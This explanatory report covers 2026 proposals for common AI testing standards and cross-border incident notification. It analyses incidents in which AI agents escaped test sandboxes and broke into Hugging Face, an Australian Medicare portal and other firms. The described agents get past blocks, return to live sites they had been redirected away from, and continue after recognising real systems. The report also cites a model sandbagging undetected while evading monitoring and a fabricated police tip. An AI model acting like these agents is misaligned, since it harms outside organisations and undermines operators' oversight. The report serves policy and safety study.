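# Common global standards for testing AI models, and notification of AI incidents between countries

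## What has been proposed, and what do the terms mean?

On 23 September 2026 France convened a meeting of the United Nations (UN) Security Council in New York to discuss the safety of increasingly capable artificial intelligence (AI). The speakers from outside government included Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, and the heads of three companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. Between them, the company heads asked governments for common standards for testing AI models, so that a result from one country is meaningful in another, and for a way to report quickly when an AI system does something dangerous.

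The Council had heard part of this before. At its first meeting on AI, in July 2023, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark told members that the most useful thing to work on at that point was ways to test systems for capabilities, misuses and safety flaws (Lederer, 2023, *Exec tells first UN council meeting that big tech can't be trusted*). Two months before the September 2026 meeting, AI agents from OpenAI (models that carry out tasks on their own, using software tools) broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. No Council meeting before September's had dealt specifically with the safety risks of more capable AI, according to Security Council Report, an organisation that follows the Council's work (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban*).

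### What Amodei and Altman asked for

Amodei, speaking by video, made three suggestions, according to dpa-AFX (2026). First, the Council could start with agreements limited enough for all member states to accept, such as a ban on AI-made biological weapons. Second, it could help build evaluation systems that keep pace with the technology. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be prevented from doing. Third, the Council could establish common global standards for testing models for the risks of loss of control and misuse. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) adds verification to the list: countries would need some way to confirm what a given model can do.

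Press accounts differ on whether he also asked for incident notification. Hürriyet Daily News (2026) reports that he called for international reporting mechanisms for serious safety incidents, while dpa-AFX and ABC News mention only testing standards. The evidence that he asked for notification is therefore weaker than the evidence on testing standards, where Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* quotes him directly. This matters little for the idea itself, since Altman asked for much the same thing at greater length.

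*OpenAI CEO 奥尔特曼联合国演讲*, from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, gives a detailed account of Altman's speech. He wanted standards that measure capabilities, assess risks, establish whether safeguards are adequate and preserve meaningful human oversight as systems grow more autonomous. Safeguards are measures that stop a capable model from being used or acting harmfully, such as refusals, filters, monitoring and limits on access. He argued that shared standards would let countries compare evidence, verify compliance and describe what is happening in common terms. He also asked for protocols for classifying and reporting incidents, so that the world can learn from failures before they become disasters, and for secure channels through which governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts could share new vulnerabilities and threats. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs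 at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) quotes him describing the reporting he wanted as "accurate and speedy".

Altman's request is wider than Amodei's. Judging whether a model's safeguards are good enough is separate from testing the model for dangerous abilities, and it is harder to standardise because it depends on who has access to the model and what they might try. Altman's channels would also carry more than incident reports. For example, countries could use them to share a newly discovered software weakness before anyone had exploited it.

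Altman left the legal force of the standards to each government, and said that they should not lock in established companies or favour closed models over open ones. Standards could entrench large developers because they can afford compliance costs that a newcomer cannot. OpenAI had published its own standards proposal the day before, according to Stanciuc's *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (2026). Altman's July proposal had a clearer central institution, an international forum led by the US that would set accepted standards and make the technology available to nations and companies that take part and follow the rules, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026).

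Other speakers that week called for some of the same measures. Delangue asked for stronger standards for monitoring and disclosing incidents. The day before, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called for the leading AI countries to share information about emerging safety risks and cooperate on testing, according to The Journal's *‘We will slow down as much as necessary’*. The United States opposed any global regulatory scheme, while Britain and France favoured common rules.

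### Misuse, loss of control and control incidents

Misuse occurs when people deliberately use an AI system to cause harm. Amodei's example was bioterrorists who use a model to build a biological weapon. Here the model does what its users ask. The danger comes from their intentions, from the uplift the model gives them (how much more they can do with it than without it), and from safeguards that failed to stop them.

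Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot readily stop or correct it. For example, an agent might copy its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) to computers its developer cannot reach, and keep working there after the developer has shut down the original.

Most of the known events of 2026 meet the first condition more clearly than the second. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes a typical one, which Anthropic disclosed in October. During a test, a model had to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed a total of 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems had not been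 compromised. Nobody told the model to do this, but nothing in Hoefer's account suggests that Anthropic was unable to stop it.

Events of this kind now have an official name in the United States, "SI control incident". "SI" stands for super intelligence, the term that US executive agencies have used for artificial intelligence since an executive order of 2026. The name comes from voluntary practices for organisations that train or test AI agents, published on 16 October 2026 by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the National Security Agency and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to the National Law Review, they define an SI control incident as an occurrence in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures by which the operator defines the task or ensures human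 oversight. The operator's limits may be explicit or implicit. A near miss is an event that did not become an incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

The visa case fits because the operator had, at least implicitly, confined the task to a practice form, and the agent went past that limit into a working government system. If a network filter had blocked the submissions at the last moment, the same behaviour might have counted as a near miss.

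In a control incident, an AI system is the source of the problem, whereas in an ordinary cyber incident somebody attacks a system or its information. The harm from a control incident need not involve hacking. The agencies' examples include unauthorised financial transactions, unauthorised messages to outsiders and the improper operation of physical machinery. The two categories overlap when an AI agent breaks into someone else's computers.

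The agencies call an action "uninstructed" only if neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed it. If an agent obeys commands that an attacker has hidden in a web page (prompt injection), the agencies treat it as instructed. They treat a model in which someone has deliberately planted a backdoor the same way. Both cases are closer to misuse. The distinction makes sense for investigators, who want to know whether the agent itself departed from its mandate, but it is much less useful in the first hours of an incident. The owner of the computers under attack sees only hostile traffic, and it may take weeks to establish whether a human attacker, a hijacked agent or an agent acting unprompted was behind it. A warning system that accepted only confirmed control incidents would have to wait for that investigation to finish, although warnings should come before it.

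Some observers think the new terms make the models sound more capable than they are. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, argues that the recent failures at the leading laboratories came from faulty test environments, which cybersecurity standards already several years old could have prevented, and not from models outsmarting their developers. He may well be right about the causes, but such events can still count as control incidents, because the agencies' examples include the exploitation of a weakness introduced by human error. Thallam himself thinks Congress could plausibly set up an incident-reporting regime.

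### Standards, duties, notifications and reports

Public discussion of the proposals tends to treat four different instruments as one. A test standard is an agreed method that specifies what to measure, under what conditions, and how to state the result. It does not require anyone to run the test. A legal duty to test requires a developer to have a model examined, usually before release, and may set consequences for failing.

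Amodei has asked for both, in different places. In a June 2026 essay, he called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties in four areas, which The Decoder lists as cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other risks. He based the proposal on the US Federal Aviation Administration, which inspects aircraft designs before they enter service. He wrote that the government "should have the power to block or deter deployment" of models that present unacceptable risks, as quoted in the Miami Herald's *Anthropic CEO says government should be able to block new models*. Anthropic aimed that proposal primarily at the US federal government, while Amodei asked the Security Council for the common method.

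A duty to test AI models and a common standard for the tests can exist separately, but each is weak alone. If developers must test their models but there is no standard, they can choose tests they expect to pass. A voluntary standard gives comparable results only for the developers who volunteer, who are probably not the ones a government would worry about most.

A notification is a short, early warning to those who may be affected or can help. It is sent before the facts are fully known, so the sender has to accept that parts of it may turn out to be wrong. An incident report is a fuller account of what happened and why, written when there is time to check the facts. It may follow a notification, but doesn't have to.

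Some AI incidents are already reported publicly, but slowly. Manifold Security, a company that sells AI security products, collected 59 publicly reported incidents between July 2025 and September 2026 in which AI agents took harmful actions that their operators did not intend. The median time from an agent's first action to public disclosure was 70 days, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*. Only 24% of the disclosures gave the full root cause, and 12% named the exact model and version.

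The 70 days run from the agent's action to publication. They therefore include any time before anyone noticed the incident, and a company may have told the victim privately long before publication. The count covers only incidents that became public, and Manifold has a commercial interest in the subject. Even so, the missing details matter. Another country that received a warning would first want to know which model was involved, so that it could check whether the same model was running on its own networks.

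### Who tests models, and why one model concerns many countries

Developers, government bodies and independent evaluators all test frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time. The government bodies are called AI security institutes, or safety institutes in some countries. According to Stanciuc, Amodei told the Council that Anthropic checks each of its models for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, biology and other fields, and makes its risk reports public. In a submission to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a scheme under which companies answer questions about how they manage risk, OpenAI said it had worked with the US and British institutes and with two independent laboratories, METR and Apollo. METR tested how well OpenAI's o1, now an old model, could work autonomously and do AI research. Apollo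 tested it for scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims other than the ones the model was given.

OpenAI wrote that it reports outside testers' findings "where possible and relevant". The developer therefore has a large say in what the public learns, even when someone else ran the test. A foreign government that was not party to the arrangement may have only the published summary.

Yet that government has a stake in the result. A developer can serve a single model over the internet to customers in dozens of countries, so a weakness in the model affects all of them at once. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can copy them and they cannot be recalled. Agents can also reach systems in countries where they have no customers. Bengio told the Council that the threat "does not respect the borders we defend". On the day of the Council meeting, the Australian prime minister, Anthony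 Albanese, told reporters that an OpenAI agent had infiltrated an Australian government website in June and accessed public and non-public files, as reported in The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. At the meeting, Delangue said that his company had used a Chinese model to help fend off OpenAI's agents because comparable American tools came with more restrictions.

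### How testing and notification depend on each other

Testing standards are mainly useful before release, when a developer or a government can still hold a model back or add safeguards. Notification begins after something has gone wrong, which can also happen before release. The visa applications and the break-in at Hugging Face both happened during tests, so a notification system that covered only models already on the market would have missed them.

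Test results make notifications more useful. Suppose a government receives a warning that an agent built on a particular model has left its test environment and is active on outside networks. How urgently the government should act depends on the model's abilities, such as finding unknown software flaws or keeping itself running without help. If testers have already measured these abilities by a method the government trusts, even a warning of a few lines can be informative. Otherwise, the government has to start with the developer's own account of what the model can do.

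Testers learn from incidents what they failed to look for, and sometimes that testing itself needs rules. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes a small case from October. Trajectory Labs, an evaluation firm, gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents looked for answers on the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, where they probed for hidden pages, tried to inject commands into its database and impersonated staff. The firm redirected them to a local copy of the site, but they worked out that it was a copy and twice got back to the real one. Trajectory Labs and Epoch each published an account, and Epoch proposed three minimum standards for the evaluation industry: informed consent before a test, active monitoring while it runs, and full reporting afterwards. Neely's essay is a short opinion piece on a personal website,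 and he grants that two reports are limited evidence for his larger claim that such documents will shape regulation. He also notes that both organisations published voluntarily and that no regulator had the mandate to ask them for anything.

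## Do the incidents of 2026 show a need for warnings between countries?

The case for warning other countries about AI incidents rests largely on the summer of 2026, when four American developers found that their models had broken into outsiders' computers. The record is unusually detailed because the developers published accounts of their own failures and an Australian minister released nearly 100 pages of government emails and text messages. It provides good evidence for warning victims and informing other developers, but much weaker evidence that a message between governments would have stopped any of the break-ins.

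### Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack computer systems. It switched off some of the safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release, and ran them in an environment with no intended route to the open internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, the AI agents escaped this environment on 8 July. From 11 to 13 July they broke into Hugging Face because they had inferred that it might host answers to the test. They obtained administrator-level control of one cluster of its servers, took a limited amount of internal data and downloaded four private code repositories.

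Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and reported it to law enforcement. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, blamed an autonomous agent system and said the company did not know which model was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's staff to Hugging Face credentials in files that OpenAI's agents had stored on an outside service. OpenAI asked Hugging Face on 20 July to replace the credentials, and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because an attacker had stolen them. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) points out that this is how OpenAI found out it was the attacker. OpenAI (2026) announced its role on 21 July.

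OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop the agents, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity. The staff on call traced it to the cyber test and advised that the test could continue. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken over an internal software server. They shut the server down and told the vendor about the flaw. OpenAI resumed cyber testing on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet a day later. Nearly all of this earlier history comes from OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research, another independent organisation that studies AI risk, reviewed the case, but OpenAI asked them to look only at 7–13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

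### The Medicare portal

On 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines. A statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, blocked it from some of the data. The agent got round the block, read non-public files and created a small test file on the server. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, did not notice. OpenAI said the non-public files held aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that it had found no evidence of access to patient records.

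OpenAI detected the breach on 11 August, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026). OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 84 days after the access. The company attributed the last month of that delay to "validating and investigating the facts", as quoted in ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

The email went to a mailbox where the public can report security flaws. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) traces what happened next from the released documents. Staff found the email almost 36 hours later, in a daily check, and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety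 standards and criminal penalties* reports that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had met Sam Altman in person earlier in September, about a week before the formal notice. OpenAI's security team had known about the breach for weeks by then.

### Anthropic, Google and a shared testing fault

Two days after OpenAI's admission, Anthropic began searching the records of its own cyber tests. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents, the earliest from April. In each one, the model was told it had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the test environment.

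The most serious case involved Claude Opus 4.7, which reached a company database containing several hundred rows of real data and carried on after recognising that the system was real. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems during the hour or so it was online. An internal research model broke into a third organisation's application, but stopped once it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic identified all three incidents on 24 July and notified the organisations on 27 July. The two it reached had noticed nothing. It was still trying to reach the third when it published its account on 30 July.

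Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies in May, during a test run by the firm Irregular. Irregular says it told all the affected developers about the problem in late July. Google confirmed the breaches only on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal reported them, according to Business Standard's *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known autonomous breakout by Google's AI* (2026). Google said it had made sure the three companies knew, but gave no date. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* adds that Google notified authorities, and that breaches at OpenAI and Meta came from the same tests. Google saw no need for a public announcement because its safety checks had worked as intended, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

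### An espionage campaign

The best-known case of misuse predates 2026, and the attackers were people. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025), Anthropic reported that a group it calls GTG-1002 had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations around the world, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. A small number of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic said with high confidence that the group was Chinese and state-sponsored.

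Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025. Over about the next ten days, it investigated, closed the accounts, told affected organisations and contacted authorities. It published its findings about two months after detecting the campaign. Anthropic itself attributed the campaign to China.

### How long each warning took

| Case | Action began | Developer learned of it | Developer told the victim | Delay from action to warning | First public account |
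|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents, Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | 19–20 July | 20 July | 9 days; the victim already knew of the attack | 16 July, by the victim |
| OpenAI agent, Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | 11 August | 10 September | 84 days | 23 September |
| Claude models, three organisations | April 2026 (earliest case) | 24 July | 27 July (two reached by 30 July) | About three to four months for the earliest case | 30 July |
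| Gemini, three companies | May 2026 | Late July at the latest, from Irregular | No date given | Unknown | 18 September |
| GTG-1002, about 30 organisations | Before mid-September 2025 | Mid-September | Within about ten days of detection | Unknown | November 2025 |

In the Medicare case, 54 days passed before OpenAI found the breach, 30 more before it sent the email, and another nine before the message reached the centre of the Australian government. Better monitoring at OpenAI would have shortened the 54 days, a reporting deadline could have cut the 30, and a named contact office staffed at all hours could have removed most of the nine. A government-to-government channel helps mainly with the last and shortest delay.

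### How many incidents there were

Nobody has a reliable total of these incidents. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent behaviour that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October 2026. His own tally, drawn from the developers' reports and other documented cases, is over 80, and he says about half of the incidents reached an outside party. Manifold Security counts 59 over a longer period, but includes only harmful actions. Both companies sell security products.

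The totals also depend on what people count. Anthropic's three incidents consisted of six test runs, four of them against the same organisation. The number of Australian government sites involved is unsettled. In September Marles said that contact with three sites other than Medicare appeared normal, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. But Infobae counts at least four instances of access, including Medicare, and cites the premier of New South Wales as saying that an OpenAI agent had got into a research database at the state's crime statistics office.

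The true number of incidents is almost certainly higher than the number disclosed. Google's case became public through a newspaper, and several victims did not know about their incidents until a developer called. All the disclosures in the Mitiga executive's count of 30 come from American companies that searched their own records. Developers that never search have nothing to disclose, so the lack of disclosures from developers in other countries is poor evidence that their agents behave better.

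### What an earlier warning would have changed

Supporters of cross-border notification argue that it would allow earlier containment. In the Hugging Face incident, however, OpenAI's own staff were best placed to contain the agents, and they had a reason to intervene two weeks before the break-in. No foreign government could have switched off the test. A warning to Hugging Face might still have helped. On 26 May, OpenAI agents in an unrelated run had used login tokens that Hugging Face users had left exposed online, and the July attack also began with exposed credentials. OpenAI has no evidence that the two events are connected. But if it had noticed the May activity and reported it to Hugging Face, Hugging Face could have looked for exposed credentials and cancelled them.

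In the Medicare case, probably little remained to contain by August except the flaw itself. OpenAI knew about the flaw, which was in a government agency's server, for a month before telling the agency, and anyone else could have found it in that time. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said that the time between detecting a flaw and exploiting it had fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours, Head Topics reports. A warning in August would have let the agency fix the flaw about a month sooner.

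GTG-1002 better supports the containment argument, because the attackers were still active and had targets in many places. Anthropic could close their Claude accounts, but it could not see their use of other companies' models or ordinary hacking tools. Governments and rival developers could have looked for that activity if they had heard about the attack quickly. It is hard to say how much they would have found, since Anthropic did contact authorities at the time.

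The cases most directly support warning the victims. Services Australia and at least two of the three organisations in Anthropic's case had detected nothing, so they would have had no reason to investigate without a message from the developer. Delay also destroys evidence. The Mitiga executive writes that organisations typically keep the relevant logs for 90 days. If the victims did the same, OpenAI's email arrived less than a week before the logs would have been deleted, and the logs of any intrusion by Claude before 28 April would have been gone by the time Anthropic made contact. He also cites a fabricated tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police, which went undetected for 72 days.

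More alarmingly, a country could mistake a runaway agent for an attack by a hostile state. Nobody seems to have made that mistake in 2026, but the conditions for it existed. OpenAI's technical report compares the agents' behaviour to coordinated attacks by traditional threat actors. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) could still refer only to an unknown "attacker". GTG-1002 had already shown that a state-sponsored group might work this way. If the victim had been a defence ministry, officials would have had a plausible suspect and several days to act on their suspicion.

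An early warning could not have prevented this at Hugging Face, because OpenAI didn't know that its own agents were responsible. Hugging Face's investigators had, however, found the hostname of one of OpenAI's servers. If they had been able to send it to a duty officer at each large developer and ask whether anyone recognised it, OpenAI might have found the connection sooner. This case suggests that a notification channel should also carry enquiries from the party under attack, whereas supporters usually describe only notices sent by the responsible party.

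The argument that other developers would learn from a warning has the clearest evidence. OpenAI's announcement on 21 July led Anthropic to start its review on 23 July. On 27 July, Anthropic told Irregular what it had found, and Irregular alerted the other developers within days. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files* reports that OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach through a wider review that the Hugging Face incident had helped to prompt.

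If OpenAI had shared what its responders found on 5 July, Anthropic might have started looking about two weeks earlier. This could have prevented an intrusion, because OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) places the three Anthropic incidents between April and July. The events of 5 July had stayed inside OpenAI's network, so a warning system would have had to cover near misses to include them. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion piece, argues for short, standard records of such events that organisations in different countries can compare. Still, companies did learn from a blog post and private messages between them, without help from governments.

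### Objections

The known harm from the incidents was small. Marles called the effects of the Medicare breach "relatively minor", and a government review found that the agent had accessed no sensitive personal data, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*. But the UN's scientific panel on AI called the Hugging Face incident "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of a path to losing human control. The agents did little damage partly because they were looking for test answers and statistics, and agents with the same access and a different task could have done far more damage. This is a reason to prepare for worse incidents, though it does not show that the ones in 2026 required an international system.

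Developers can also tell victims directly, and in these cases they mostly did. Anthropic did so three days after finding its incidents. OpenAI's later conduct is perhaps the critics' best evidence, because it improved without a treaty. OpenAI's head of strategy, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary committee in October that the company now monitored models in real time during tests, which had enabled it to warn the New South Wales government about another improper access within 48 hours, Infobae reports. But the improvement came after public anger from a prime minister, which a small company abroad could not have prompted, and OpenAI itself says it would support mandatory disclosure.

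Existing cyber channels might also be enough. Services Australia reported the breach to the national cyber security centre on 15 September, the day it confirmed the flaw. OpenAI could have sent its message to the centre on 10 September, or in August. A phone number and an instruction to use it would have solved much of the problem. A separate AI channel would be worth building only if it carried information that cyber channels do not already handle well, such as which model was involved and whether copies of it are still running elsewhere.

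Many of the incidents came from faulty test set-ups, which a domestic rule could address. Anthropic accepts that checking every route to the internet before a test, and monitoring the test as it ran, would have made its incidents less likely. The same precautions would probably have caught the Gemini case. They would have been less likely to stop the agents that reached Hugging Face, because those agents exploited a flaw nobody knew about. A rule requiring isolation would not have covered the Medicare agent, whose task was to do research on the internet, or tests in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately left internet access open.

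The domestic rule would also have to be American, since all four developers are based in the United States. Australia is trying to act on its own, and on 10 November its government accepted all 18 recommendations of its review. On reporting, the recommendation is only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), although headlines announced compulsory reporting. A reporting deadline could have shortened the 30 days OpenAI spent checking its facts, but the 54 days before it noticed the breach depended on how it monitored its own tests.

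## What would a common test for misuse have to measure?

Testers run misuse evaluations to find out, before release, how much a model would add to what people such as the GTG-1002 attackers can already do. The answer depends on the people as well as the model, since a trained virologist and a first-year student would get stuck at different points.

### From a threat to a test

Testers start by stating who might do what harm, and with what resources. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, covers only harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be something the same people could not have caused, at that scale or cost, with existing tools such as those available in 2021.

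The test must next identify the steps that hold such a person back. For biological weapons, OpenAI divides the work into five stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. A model with a mediocre average score across all five may still add a lot of danger if it gets people past the stage where they usually fail, while excellence at a stage most people can already manage adds little.

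Testers then try the model on the difficult steps. They start with quick tests, such as question sets that a computer can mark. OpenAI decides in advance what score would suggest that a model has reached a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which the company requires stronger safeguards. It can then order slower work, such as expert reviews or laboratory studies.

A test's result depends heavily on elicitation, the tester's effort to bring out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, training or computing budget. OpenAI's policy is to test a version that almost never refuses, at the highest settings and with the best available tools. It still treats the result as a lower bound, because users may find better methods later. A model may also underperform on purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, which the company released in September,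 could do this without detection when testers pushed it to evade monitoring.

To measure uplift, testers have to compare people who have the model with similar people who don't, because a high score for the model alone doesn't show it. *Human uplift trials* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, describes a trial in which Anthropic gave groups of 8–10 people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The institute listed no such trial for the six other developers it examined, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A planning trial is quick to run, but a good plan doesn't show that its author could carry it out.

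### A trial with 153 novices

The best public evidence on practical laboratory work comes from a randomised trial in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, eight weeks to carry out tasks that model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers used a modified adeno-associated virus carrying a fluorescent protein gene as a stand-in for a dangerous virus. After safety training and a four-hour course in using language models, participants had to work out the methods themselves and pick materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

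Seventy-seven participants could use the internet and any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) switched off. The other 76 could use the internet but no language models. The main measure was how many people completed a core sequence of growing human cells, assembling two DNA molecules and producing the virus. Four people with models completed it (5.2%), compared with five people without them (6.6%).

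This difference means very little, because it rests on nine successes in total. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models cutting a novice's chance of success to about a quarter or multiplying it by about 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By the usual sample-size formula, a trial would need roughly 350 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

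Partial progress was more informative. People with models had a higher success rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. In cell culture, 68.8% of them succeeded, against 55.3% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. A statistical model that pooled all five tasks in the trial gave an estimated uplift of 1.42 times for a "typical" task (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) and 1.32 times for the core sequence (0.69 to 2.35). Both intervals include 1, the value for no effect, though the estimated probability of some benefit on a typical task was 85.5%. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than one they had committed to beforehand.

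The trial is evidence against very large effects for these models and users. But an uplift of 2.6 times would raise a success rate of 6.6% to about 17%, and a government might well care about that if many people were trying.

The results are also hard to apply to current models. Participants started with the Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI o3 generation, and got GPT-5 only in the last weeks. These models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the cloning task, and later ones may make fewer such errors. Participants were also not especially skilled at getting useful answers from the models. About 40% of those with access to models never uploaded an image, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. On the other hand, a real attacker would have to find the materials and set up a laboratory, which the researchers did for their participants. The researchers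 warn against treating their estimate as a worst case.

A trial like this takes too long to repeat before every release. Hong and colleagues finished theirs in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. A common standard could more plausibly use an occasional trial to check whether quicker tests, such as benchmarks, predict what people can do in a laboratory. This trial suggests that high benchmark scores may overstate that ability.

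### Ten attempts at a simulated network

Uplift is easier to study in cybersecurity, because a model can carry out much of the attack itself. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a simulated company network called The Last Ones, which an attacker can take over in 32 steps. The institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model averaged 16. A later version completed the network in 6 of 10 attempts, according to the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

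It is tempting to conclude that the later version was twice as good, but ten attempts can't show this. Suppose the true success rate is p. The rate observed in ten attempts will usually fall within 1.96 standard errors of p, and the standard error is the square root of p(1 − p)/10. A 95% interval collects every value of p for which the observed result falls inside that range. For three successes, its ends are the solutions of

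(0.3 − p)² = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/10,

which are about 11% and 60%. For six successes, replacing 0.3 with 0.6 gives about 31% and 83%. The two intervals overlap from 31% to 60%. If the two versions were equally capable and had nine successes in twenty attempts between them, chance alone would produce a gap of three or more about 37% of the time.

The institute would need about 40 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of telling a true success rate of 30% from one of 60%. It allowed up to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) for each attempt, so this would be expensive. Results on a second simulated network, Cooling Tower, do suggest that the later version was better. It completed that network in 3 of 10 attempts, and the earlier version had failed to complete it.

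The same uncertainty affects comparisons between companies' models. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the first version of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that sceptics have cited similar scores on several cyber benchmarks as a reason to doubt Anthropic's claims about its model. They may be right, but with only ten attempts each, either model could still be much better than the other at this task. A common standard should at least require testers to publish the number of attempts and an uncertainty interval with each success rate.

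The institute gave the models network access at the start of the test, which had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. The results therefore apply to small, poorly defended networks, and more attempts would not change that. The institute says it can't tell whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended networks, and it is now building tests with active defences.

### Where companies draw the line

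A test result leads to action only if someone has decided how much ability is too much. For now, developers set these thresholds themselves. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one threshold for known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and another for novel ones (CB-2). OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical, in each area it tracks.

| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
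| Known chemical or biological weapons | CB-1: can significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain, and deploy, weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage | High: gives novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, that enables them to create known threats |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | CB-2: can replace the rare specialist whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop and deploy a novel weapon | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or can make a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention |
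| Cyberattacks | No threshold in the policy's table | High: removes bottlenecks to attacks, for example by automating them against reasonably hardened targets. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a general goal |

The same model could meet one biological threshold but not another, even though the thresholds look similar. A model that could make a known, regulated pathogen with no human help would reach OpenAI's Critical level, but not necessarily CB-2, which concerns novel weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. To reach OpenAI's High level, a model only has to help create a weapon, while to reach CB-1 it must also help deploy one.

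OpenAI and Anthropic also use different baselines. OpenAI compares its High level with the tools of 2021, before most people had access to a capable chatbot. For CB-2, Anthropic compares with a world in which the best AI models are those of 2023. A trial for OpenAI's threshold would therefore need a control group without language models, roughly like the one in Hong and colleagues' trial, while a trial for Anthropic's would need a control group with a model from 2023.

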